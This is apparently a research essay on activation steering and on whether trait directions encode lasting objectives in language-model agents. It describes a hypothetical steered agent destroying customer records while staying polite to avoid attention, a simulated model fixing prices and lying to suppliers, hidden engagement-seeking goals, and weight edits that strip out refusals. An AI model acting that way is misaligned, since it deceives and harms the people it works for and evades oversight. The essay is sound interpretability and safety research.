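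Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, steered agents through much longer tasks. They collected successful and failed runs by a stronger model and replayed them through a smaller one to build a vector. They added the vector once before each of the smaller model's responses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, steering raised the number of tasks completed from 30 to 35 for Qwen3.6-27B, from 18 to 23 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 3 to 9 for GPT-OSS-20B.

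The gains are small, and the vectors were tested on the same benchmark that supplied the runs, but a fixed vector can evidently be applied throughout a long task without ruining the agent's work. The vector represented a way of responding to feedback rather than a character trait. The scores measured whether the agent finished, so an effect concentrated in the first few steps could produce the same scores.

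Steering can also change how many steps a run takes, which makes it difficult to compare runs by step number. In an example from *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), an agent took 33 steps without steering and 14 with it. At step 14, the steered agent had finished and the unsteered one was less than halfway through, so comparing their behaviour at that step would be little help in judging whether the vector's effect had lasted.

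### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have added a trait direction to a tool-using agent and scored the trait at each step of a long run. For chat, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports scores at intervals over 20 turns. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) studies steering in economic games but leaves repeated games to future work.

Scores for whole runs can't replace scores for each step. Suppose a malice vector gives an agent a 1% chance of a harmful action at each of 200 steps. The chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A vector that gives a 4% chance at each of the first 50 steps and has no effect after that also gives 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). A count of runs with a harmful action would not distinguish an effect that lasts the whole run from one that stops after a quarter of it.

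The closest existing experiment uses prompts rather than steering vectors. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to trade as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. Each model made 102 daily decisions to buy, hold or sell a share, and received the resulting gain or loss after each one. The prompts changed how the models traded, but seldom produced a stable strategy that fitted the persona. In some cases, trading settled into a narrow habit, such as making the same choice almost every day, while in others it varied a lot between repetitions.

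This would matter for a steering test too. An agent that holds its shares on all 102 days is perfectly consistent, but it may have stopped responding to the market. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the variety of each run's actions with entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of decisions on which the model chose action a. H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and about 1.10 if it makes all three equally often. They also checked whether actions depended on events in the way the persona implies, for example whether a loss-averse model was more likely to hold after a loss than after a gain.

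To measure persistence directly, a researcher could use a task with hundreds of steps, such as the customer-records job in the first section, and place the same kinds of test situation throughout it. A rude complaint might arrive near steps 10, 50, 100 and 190, and the agent might find an unprotected backup at other points. The wording would have to vary and the order change between runs, so that a harder situation late in the task didn't look like fading. A judge would score each response for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher would record whether the agent's tool calls still worked and how far it had got in the task.

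A steered run soon diverges from an unsteered one, because one changed action alters everything that follows. For this reason, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) notes that its measurements, which came from unsteered runs, don't describe the activations of a steered agent. Replay offers a way around this problem. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) replayed a recorded run up to a chosen step, inserted a text message, and let the agent continue. It measured the message's effect as the new run's score minus the original's.

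The same method would work with a vector. The researcher would save the agent's files, transcript and cache at step 100 of a steered run, then continue from there in the same three ways as in the test for long answers, to separate the effect of continuing to add the vector from the effects of the cache and the text. In another set of runs, the researcher would leave the agent unsteered until step 100 and then add the vector. If the vector had a strong effect at that point when newly added, but not when it had been on since the start, something in the steered history would be weakening it. If both effects were weak, late steps might just be harder to steer.

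Notes that the agent saved to a file remain after the researcher switches the vector off and recomputes the transcript. The researcher should therefore run another continuation after replacing the notes and other steered text with neutral versions that contain the same facts.

All of these conditions need matched random vectors, an unsteered baseline, and a steering strength chosen from a curve measured in the agent. They also need many runs. With 100 continuations per condition, a fall in hostile responses from 60% to 40% would be nearly three standard errors, but a fall to 50% would be only about one and a half.

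## Deciding whether a trait direction encodes a lasting objective

The argument that a trait direction reveals what a model is trying to achieve has four steps:

1. Adding the direction to a model's activations brings out the trait.
2. Fine-tuning that changes the trait moves the model along the same direction.
3. The direction therefore encodes what the model is trying to achieve.
4. A few directions cover most of the differences between characters, so a model can have only a few objectives.

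Experiments support steps 1 and 2 directly. Steps 3 and 4 are interpretations, and people who accept the experiments still disagree about them.

### Who defends and disputes each step

The least disputed step is that adding a direction brings out a trait. *Persona vectors*, Anthropic's summary of work by Chen and colleagues, describes the directions as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. "Control" fits the average effect but is too strong for individual inputs, since many steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on a sizeable share of them.

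The link between these directions and fine-tuning is also well supported, and Marks and colleagues count it as evidence for persona selection.

But fine-tuning also leaves directions that have little to do with character. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. When the researchers added this bias to the activations as a steering vector, the model reproduced the style and content of the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on recipes could therefore have a strong recipe direction without pursuing any objective. Mixing in unrelated chat data weakened the signal, so models trained this narrowly may not be typical.

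Some advocates of persona selection defend inferring an objective from a trait. Marks and colleagues argue that a model must represent the Assistant's psychology, including its goals and desires, to simulate the Assistant. *R²A* (2026), which proposes a method for making models follow a given persona, takes persona selection to mean that the persona's goals, traits and tendencies organise what the model writes.

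Even so, Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's goals belong to a persona. In their "operating system view", the model only runs the simulation, and any agency belongs to the simulated characters. They contrast this with a system that has a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch to whichever persona keeps the current user talking. The system then pursues engagement although none of its personas has that goal, and reading the personas' trait directions wouldn't reveal it.

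Marks and colleagues also describe a preference that appears outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The researchers don't think such observations settle where a system's agency lies.

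*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) looked at whether a persona changes the goals a model chooses. Models picked their own goals to practise, and telling them to act as human participants had small effects that varied between models and measures. This is weak evidence against a link between persona and goals, because the persona came from a prompt and "a human participant" is not a very distinctive character.

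The claim that few directions mean few objectives is the weakest step. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from alien drives. That limits the kinds of motive a model might have, but an ambitious character could want to run a company, win an election or take over a server. They also describe persona simulation as machinery that training can adapt to specific goals and beliefs, which implies that the same few traits could serve many goals. Ten directions with three settings each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and none of these settings would specify which company or server the character wants to control.

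The number of directions is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues suspect that their data miss some dimensions of persona, and call the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a single linear direction "likely flawed". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* examines 53 traits in four areas, including primary teaching and work as an agent, and notes that earlier inventories covered small, narrowly chosen sets. A list of directions may be short partly because researchers have looked for few traits.

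Other critics doubt that persona selection describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of giving it answers to imitate. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* accepts that imitation training shifts a model between characters it already knows, but questions whether reinforcement learning does the same. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning models perform better because they do something other than simulate a persona, but concedes that Claude has kept a similar character through reinforcement learning.

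Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a system can pursue goals without any persona, since networks with no pre-training have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning. They expect much more post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals independent of a persona, although they noticed no decline in the theory's predictive value during 2025.

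### Five criteria for an objective

To decide whether a direction encodes an objective, a researcher needs tests that separate an objective from a disposition. Five criteria follow from the definition of a long-horizon objective in the first section:

- **It holds across inputs.** The objective should influence every choice that bears on it, however the situation is worded.
- **It outlasts the push.** If steering has installed an objective, the model should go on pursuing it after the researcher stops adding the vector.
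- **It recovers after a disturbance.** A model that has been distracted or blocked should return to the objective.
- **It changes means when circumstances change.** If one route closes, the model should look for another route to the same outcome.
- **It governs actions as well as words.** The model should do what serves the objective, even when that involves saying something else.

A strong disposition could meet some of these criteria. For example, a model could be rude across inputs and in its actions. Recovery and a change of means are the most informative criteria, because a tendency to respond in a certain manner doesn't by itself make a model return to an unfinished plan or try a new route.

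Models have internal states that meet a similar standard over short spans. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) requires, among other things, that a sub-goal be present before the action begins and that the same encoding work through different means. It found attention heads carrying such an encoding, whose output could trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, and so through different tokens.

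*Goal Encoding in LLMs* also notes that a transformer can't keep passing a state from token to token over a long sequence, because it runs out of layers. Each time one token's activations read a value from an earlier token, the result appears at least one layer higher, so a value passed this way would reach the top of an 80-layer model after at most 80 steps. A model can avoid this limit by reading directly from the original token or by writing the state down as text. An objective that lasts for thousands of tokens must rely on one of these methods or on weights that produce it afresh each time.

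Internal plans also seem to become less precise over longer spans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* trained small networks to predict an agent's upcoming actions from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. They predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time, all of the next five 7.3% of the time, and all of the next seven 3.8% of the time. Random guessing among four actions would get seven in a row right 0.006% of the time, but real sequences are more regular than random ones, so that rate is easy to beat. The activations seem to contain a coarse plan, but that is far from an objective that lasts 200 steps.

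### Editing a value the model computes from

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) describe an edit that does change a state the model goes on to use. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one.

One of their two sets of rules is mathematically equivalent to turning and flipping a square card. Part of the card's state depends only on whether the numbers of quarter turns and flips are odd or even, so the model can work it out by counting the moves. The rest is a hidden bit that depends on their order. For example, a quarter turn then a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where a flip then a quarter turn would leave it, although the counts are the same.

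The researchers gave the model the correct sequence of states up to a certain point. They then edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit to represent the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

The next hidden bit matched the edited state in 91% of cases under the card rules and in 80% under the other set of rules. Random edits of the same kind produced a match in about 2% of cases. In Mistral-7B, the edits succeeded in 93% to 94% of cases. The edit covered 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, but changing one or two was enough.

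An edit could also produce the right output by pushing the model towards a particular answer. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, and the model's answer changed as the rules required. They also transplanted activations from another run where the same state had led to a different answer. Under the second set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the transplanted run's answer in 20%. The edit therefore supplied a state from which the model computed its answer, and they call such a state a register.

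When the model wrote its own trace under the card rules, it followed the edited state in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps. The effect was less reliable under the other rules. It probably lasts partly because the model writes down each new state and then reads it.

The same test could apply to objectives. Write the model's action as

action = π(g, x)

where g is the objective, x the circumstances and π the model's way of choosing an action. If steering changes g to g′, the model should choose π(g′, x) in every situation, and these actions may look quite different from one another. If steering only favours a certain kind of action, the model will drift towards that action whether or not it serves g′. With the customer-records agent from the first section, a researcher could keep the vector fixed and vary which routes to destroying the records are open. An objective should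 lead the agent to delete the files where deletion is possible, overwrite them where only that is possible, and behave politely where a quarrel would draw attention.

### Vectors far larger than the natural change

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works the way the register edit does. They used function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation. They built each vector by averaging the output of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task. Function vectors are not trait directions, so the results apply to traits only by analogy.

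On the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases. It changed behaviour nearly as well as the register edit did. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the register, so it wasn't simply writing the new state there.

The main comparison used two word tasks, changing verbs from present to past in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Each model first saw examples with their answers shuffled, which hid the task. The researchers then changed the activation at the last prompt token and measured how much this boosted the right answer. They compared this boost with the one from copying in activations from a properly prompted run at the chosen layer and all later layers.

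| Change at the last prompt token | Gain in Qwen, as a share of the reference | Gain in Llama, as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Properly prompted activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The "natural size" is the distance between the activations of the shuffled run and the properly prompted run at that layer. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they had almost no effect when shrunk to the natural size. Steering worked here by pushing the activation far beyond where a proper prompt would have put it.

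The direction mattered in Llama, where four other vectors of the same length had little or no positive effect. In Qwen, three vectors built in other ways, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one, with gains of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.18 for a random vector. A steering vector's name can therefore describe how the researcher built it better than it describes what the vector does.

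Shih and colleagues also tested whether the push turns into a state that sustains itself. Across four word tasks and two models, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If early layers had converted the push into a lasting task state, subtracting the vector shouldn't matter much. But subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector in late layers, where unrelated vectors also began to change the answer.

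The researchers also reassigned the answer labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old ones. If the vector represented "give the correct answer", its whole effect should have shifted to the new labels.

The subtraction test covers only one pass through the layers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that brief steering can affect a whole answer. Steering may fail to create a lasting internal state but still change the first word, which then constrains the rest of the answer.

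The figures of 77 and 26 also shouldn't be applied to traits. In the conversation tests described earlier, the vectors for roles, honesty and compassion were only about two to four times the size of the natural change. Steering in those tests covered many tokens instead of one, which may be why smaller vectors were enough. Trait steering thus looks closer to natural than function-vector steering, but it is still larger than the change it is meant to imitate.

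### Altruism, forgiveness and money

*Persona Vectors in Games* tested whether trait directions affect a model's choices as well as its words. The researchers built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and had the steered model play economic games, choosing an action and explaining why. A judge model rated how strongly each response expressed the trait.

Altruism passed this test fairly well. In the Dictator Game, one player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another. The unsteered model gave 15 dollars on average, and the steered model gave up to 55. The model also wrote about kindness in its explanations when steered towards altruism, and about utility when steered away from it.

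Steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish at low strengths, but at higher strengths the model offered more money again in two of the games. Turning a single desire to benefit others up or down wouldn't produce this pattern. The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

Words also changed more than actions. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating, while the payment rose by only half. (Responses became less coherent at strengths this high.)

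Steering toward forgiveness raised the forgiveness rating of the model's words in every game, but in several games it made the model's choices less forgiving. In the Trust Game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. After a past betrayal, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around 30 dollars. The unsteered model more often sympathised with the other player and considered what it could gain.

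A small first payment might be a sensible way to restore trust if more rounds followed. But the researchers describe all their games as one-shot, so there was no later round in which the caution could help. The vector seems to have elicited the language of forgiveness more than an aim to forgive. However, the study used one small model, and the same judge model rated the traits and extracted the choices.

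One result supports a closer connection between trait directions and behavior. The researchers built a separate vector for the expectation that other players will be altruistic, and it changed the model's predictions about others more than the altruism vector did. If the altruism vector only made generosity more prominent as a topic, it should have affected the model's own behavior and its predictions about others roughly equally.

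### What a fixed vector can carry

An objective has to influence different decisions in different ways, but a steering vector is the same every time it is added. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* examines what a vector can't do because it is fixed. In its experiments, the change that a sentence such as "I can't stand jazz music" causes in a model's activations was stored as a vector and added in a later conversation on a related subject.

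When the sentence is in the prompt, the attention mechanism computes its effect separately for each new question. The stored vector is an average of those effects. According to the paper, averaging removes whatever depends on the question and leaves only what is constant across questions.

The results for facts fit this account. Two Qwen3.5 models used the dog's name properly in 96% to 98% of replies when it was in the prompt, but in at most 15% with the stored vector. At higher strengths, the model mostly repeated the name. The vector also never helped the models answer yes-or-no questions about the facts.

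Broad leanings, such as being vegetarian, survived better. A judge scored each reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against the user, and 0 if they did neither or the reply was incoherent. At moderate strength, the stored vector raised the average score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one. Putting the sentence in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81, respectively.

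At twice that strength, the original judge rated 61% and 41% of the replies incoherent, and the leanings failed their preregistered test. A panel of judges from other model families was more lenient and found clearer gains. The effect was strong for vegetarians and vegans but absent for people with coeliac disease or lactose intolerance, although all four leanings should rule out certain foods.

How the vector was built could even reverse its effect. When the researcher subtracted the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan", the stored dislike of jazz worked as intended, but when they subtracted an average over similar dislikes of other music, the model recommended jazz. Trait directions built by subtracting the opposite trait avoid this particular problem, but the result shows that a direction doesn't always have the same meaning as the text used to build it.

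The constant part of an objective does little to determine which action to take next. After the customer-records agent loses permission to delete a file, the objective of destroying the records calls for a different action than it did one step earlier. Averaging over many steps would remove this difference.

But the register edit was constant too, and its effect still depended on the next move, because later layers read the edited value and combined it with that move. A fixed vector could set an objective if the model already had a mechanism that read the vector and computed what the objective required in each situation. The question is whether such a mechanism exists for trait directions, and nobody appears to have run the register test on a trait direction.

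### When the behaviour returns but the edit stays

Researchers can also build steering into a model's weights, which removes the need to keep adding a vector. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them further. To suppress refusals, they changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

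W′ = W − ddᵀW

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If the original matrix would output (3, 1) and d were (1, 0), the edited matrix would output (0, 1). In two of the models, the edit removed only part of the component along d, and the amount varied by layer. A separate experiment strengthened a direction for brief answers.

They measured how much of the effect survived further training with

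P = (R_base − R_tuned) / (R_base − R_steered)

where each R is the refusal rate at one stage. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of harmful requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after further training on example answers. P is therefore (0.96 − 0.51)/(0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so about half of the effect survived.

Across the five models, training on example answers removed an average of 69% of the effect on refusal, although only about 0.1% of those examples were refusals. Training with a reward model removed only 2%, even though the reward model gave low scores to harmful answers. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so Glass and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the method. Answers stayed brief on average after both kinds of training, but in one model training on examples removed the brevity entirely.

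Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run, even where refusals had largely returned. The models must have regained the behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues didn't identify.

This weakens the case for inferring an objective from a direction. A researcher who inspected the refusal direction in these weights would wrongly conclude that the model no longer refuses. If a model can produce the same behaviour in several ways, inspecting one direction can't rule out a disposition, let alone an objective.

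Refusals returned only after further training, and the amount that returned depended heavily on that training. This fits relearning from examples at least as well as it fits a hidden objective. The experiment concerns refusal and brevity, so it can't show how a direction for malice or ambition would behave.

### The criteria applied to trait directions

The table compares the evidence from this and earlier sections with the five criteria. It covers directions that a researcher adds while the model runs. Where tests on trait directions are missing, it uses results for other kinds of direction.

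| Criterion | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Holds across inputs | Average effects often carry over to new prompts, but in some datasets up to half of the inputs move the wrong way | Partly met |
| Outlasts the push | Text written under steering kept about half of the effect on refusal; the function vectors of Shih and colleagues left no sign of a self-sustaining state | Met through the text in some cases |
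| Recovers after a disturbance | Models sometimes return to the prompted task; no test has interrupted a steered trait to see whether it comes back | Untested |
| Changes means | A persistence vector didn't make an agent vary its strategy; a function vector's effect stayed partly tied to old labels | No evidence that it is met |
| Governs actions as well as words | In *Persona Vectors in Games*, altruism steering changed payments, but forgiveness steering made words and choices diverge | Depends on the trait |

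The criteria that best separate an objective from a disposition have the least evidence. Most tests have measured whether the trait appears, which would be expected under either interpretation.

### What a failed push can and can't show

When steering is unreliable, the ability to steer a model along a direction is weaker evidence that the direction encodes the model's objective. If adding a vector made the model pursue a single aim, the effect shouldn't reverse on a third of the inputs or appear in the model's explanations but not its choices. The most natural explanation for these results is that the vector changes how the model responds rather than what it pursues.

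The failures are much weaker evidence about whether the model has an objective at all, because copying an activation can fail to transfer a task that the model does represent. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the properly prompted model certainly represented the task, since it performed it. Yet copying its activation into another run at one token and one layer had almost no effect. The representation may be spread over several tokens and layers, or later layers may construct it.

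The same could be true of malice or ambition. A vector may fail to activate an objective the model has because it is too weak, too strong, in the wrong layer, or a poor average of several directions. Steering too strongly can also produce malicious text in a model that has no malicious objective. Whether steering succeeds or fails is therefore weaker evidence about the model's objectives than it seems.

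Persistence tests are also limited because, as the first section explained, how quickly an added vector's effect decays doesn't show how long a trained trait would last. The weights can produce a trained persona afresh at every token. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room near the same temperature without storing past readings, because it compares the current temperature with a fixed setting.

Fine-tuned weights act at every token, so a trained objective could last indefinitely even if every added vector faded within a sentence. To test a trained persona, a researcher has to observe the fine-tuned model through a long task, block its progress and see what it does next. Evidence that a model's character drifts during some conversations suggests that using the same weights at every token doesn't guarantee stability, because the text changes what the weights produce.

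This argument is only a partial defense of persona selection. It shows that a lasting objective is compatible with steering effects that fade, but not that trait directions encode such an objective. A disposition that is repeatedly renewed would produce the same behavior as a lasting objective until the situation required a new means to the same end.

### Whether the prompted task is the more stable aim

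When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic, it sometimes restarted and returned to the user's question while the vector was still active. This return to the prompted task looks like the recovery an objective should produce. The experiment doesn't establish that the task is a more stable aim than anything the vector installs, although one could infer this from the result.

Other evidence suggests that models can flexibly pursue goals given in a prompt. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits. It pursued that goal by different means, agreeing on prices with competitors and lying to suppliers to reduce costs.

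But the comparison with steering is uneven. The steered concepts were topics such as body positions, which give a model nothing to achieve. The question also stayed in the context, where the model could reread it. And even the 70B model rarely returned visibly to the prompted task in its steered answers.

The inference also reveals little about the model's own values. If models return to following whatever instruction is in the prompt, the stability comes from the instruction, and they might return to a harmful instruction as reliably as to a harmless one. When Yang and colleagues transplanted traces written under steering into the unsteered model, it answered about half of the requests it had previously refused, which suggests a similar dependence on text.

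A fairer test would set one goal in the prompt and use a vector to favour a conflicting one. For example, the prompt could ask for an accurate report while the vector favoured making a particular supplier look good. After the agent had started work, the researcher would interrupt it with an unrelated request and record which goal it resumed. In half of the runs, the researcher would remove the original instruction, and any text that restated it, from the context before the interruption. If the agent returned to the prompted goal only when it could still read the instruction, that goal's stability would come from the text. If the agent returned to the vector's goal, and found a new way to reach it when the first was blocked, that would be the strongest evidence so far that a direction can encode an objective.
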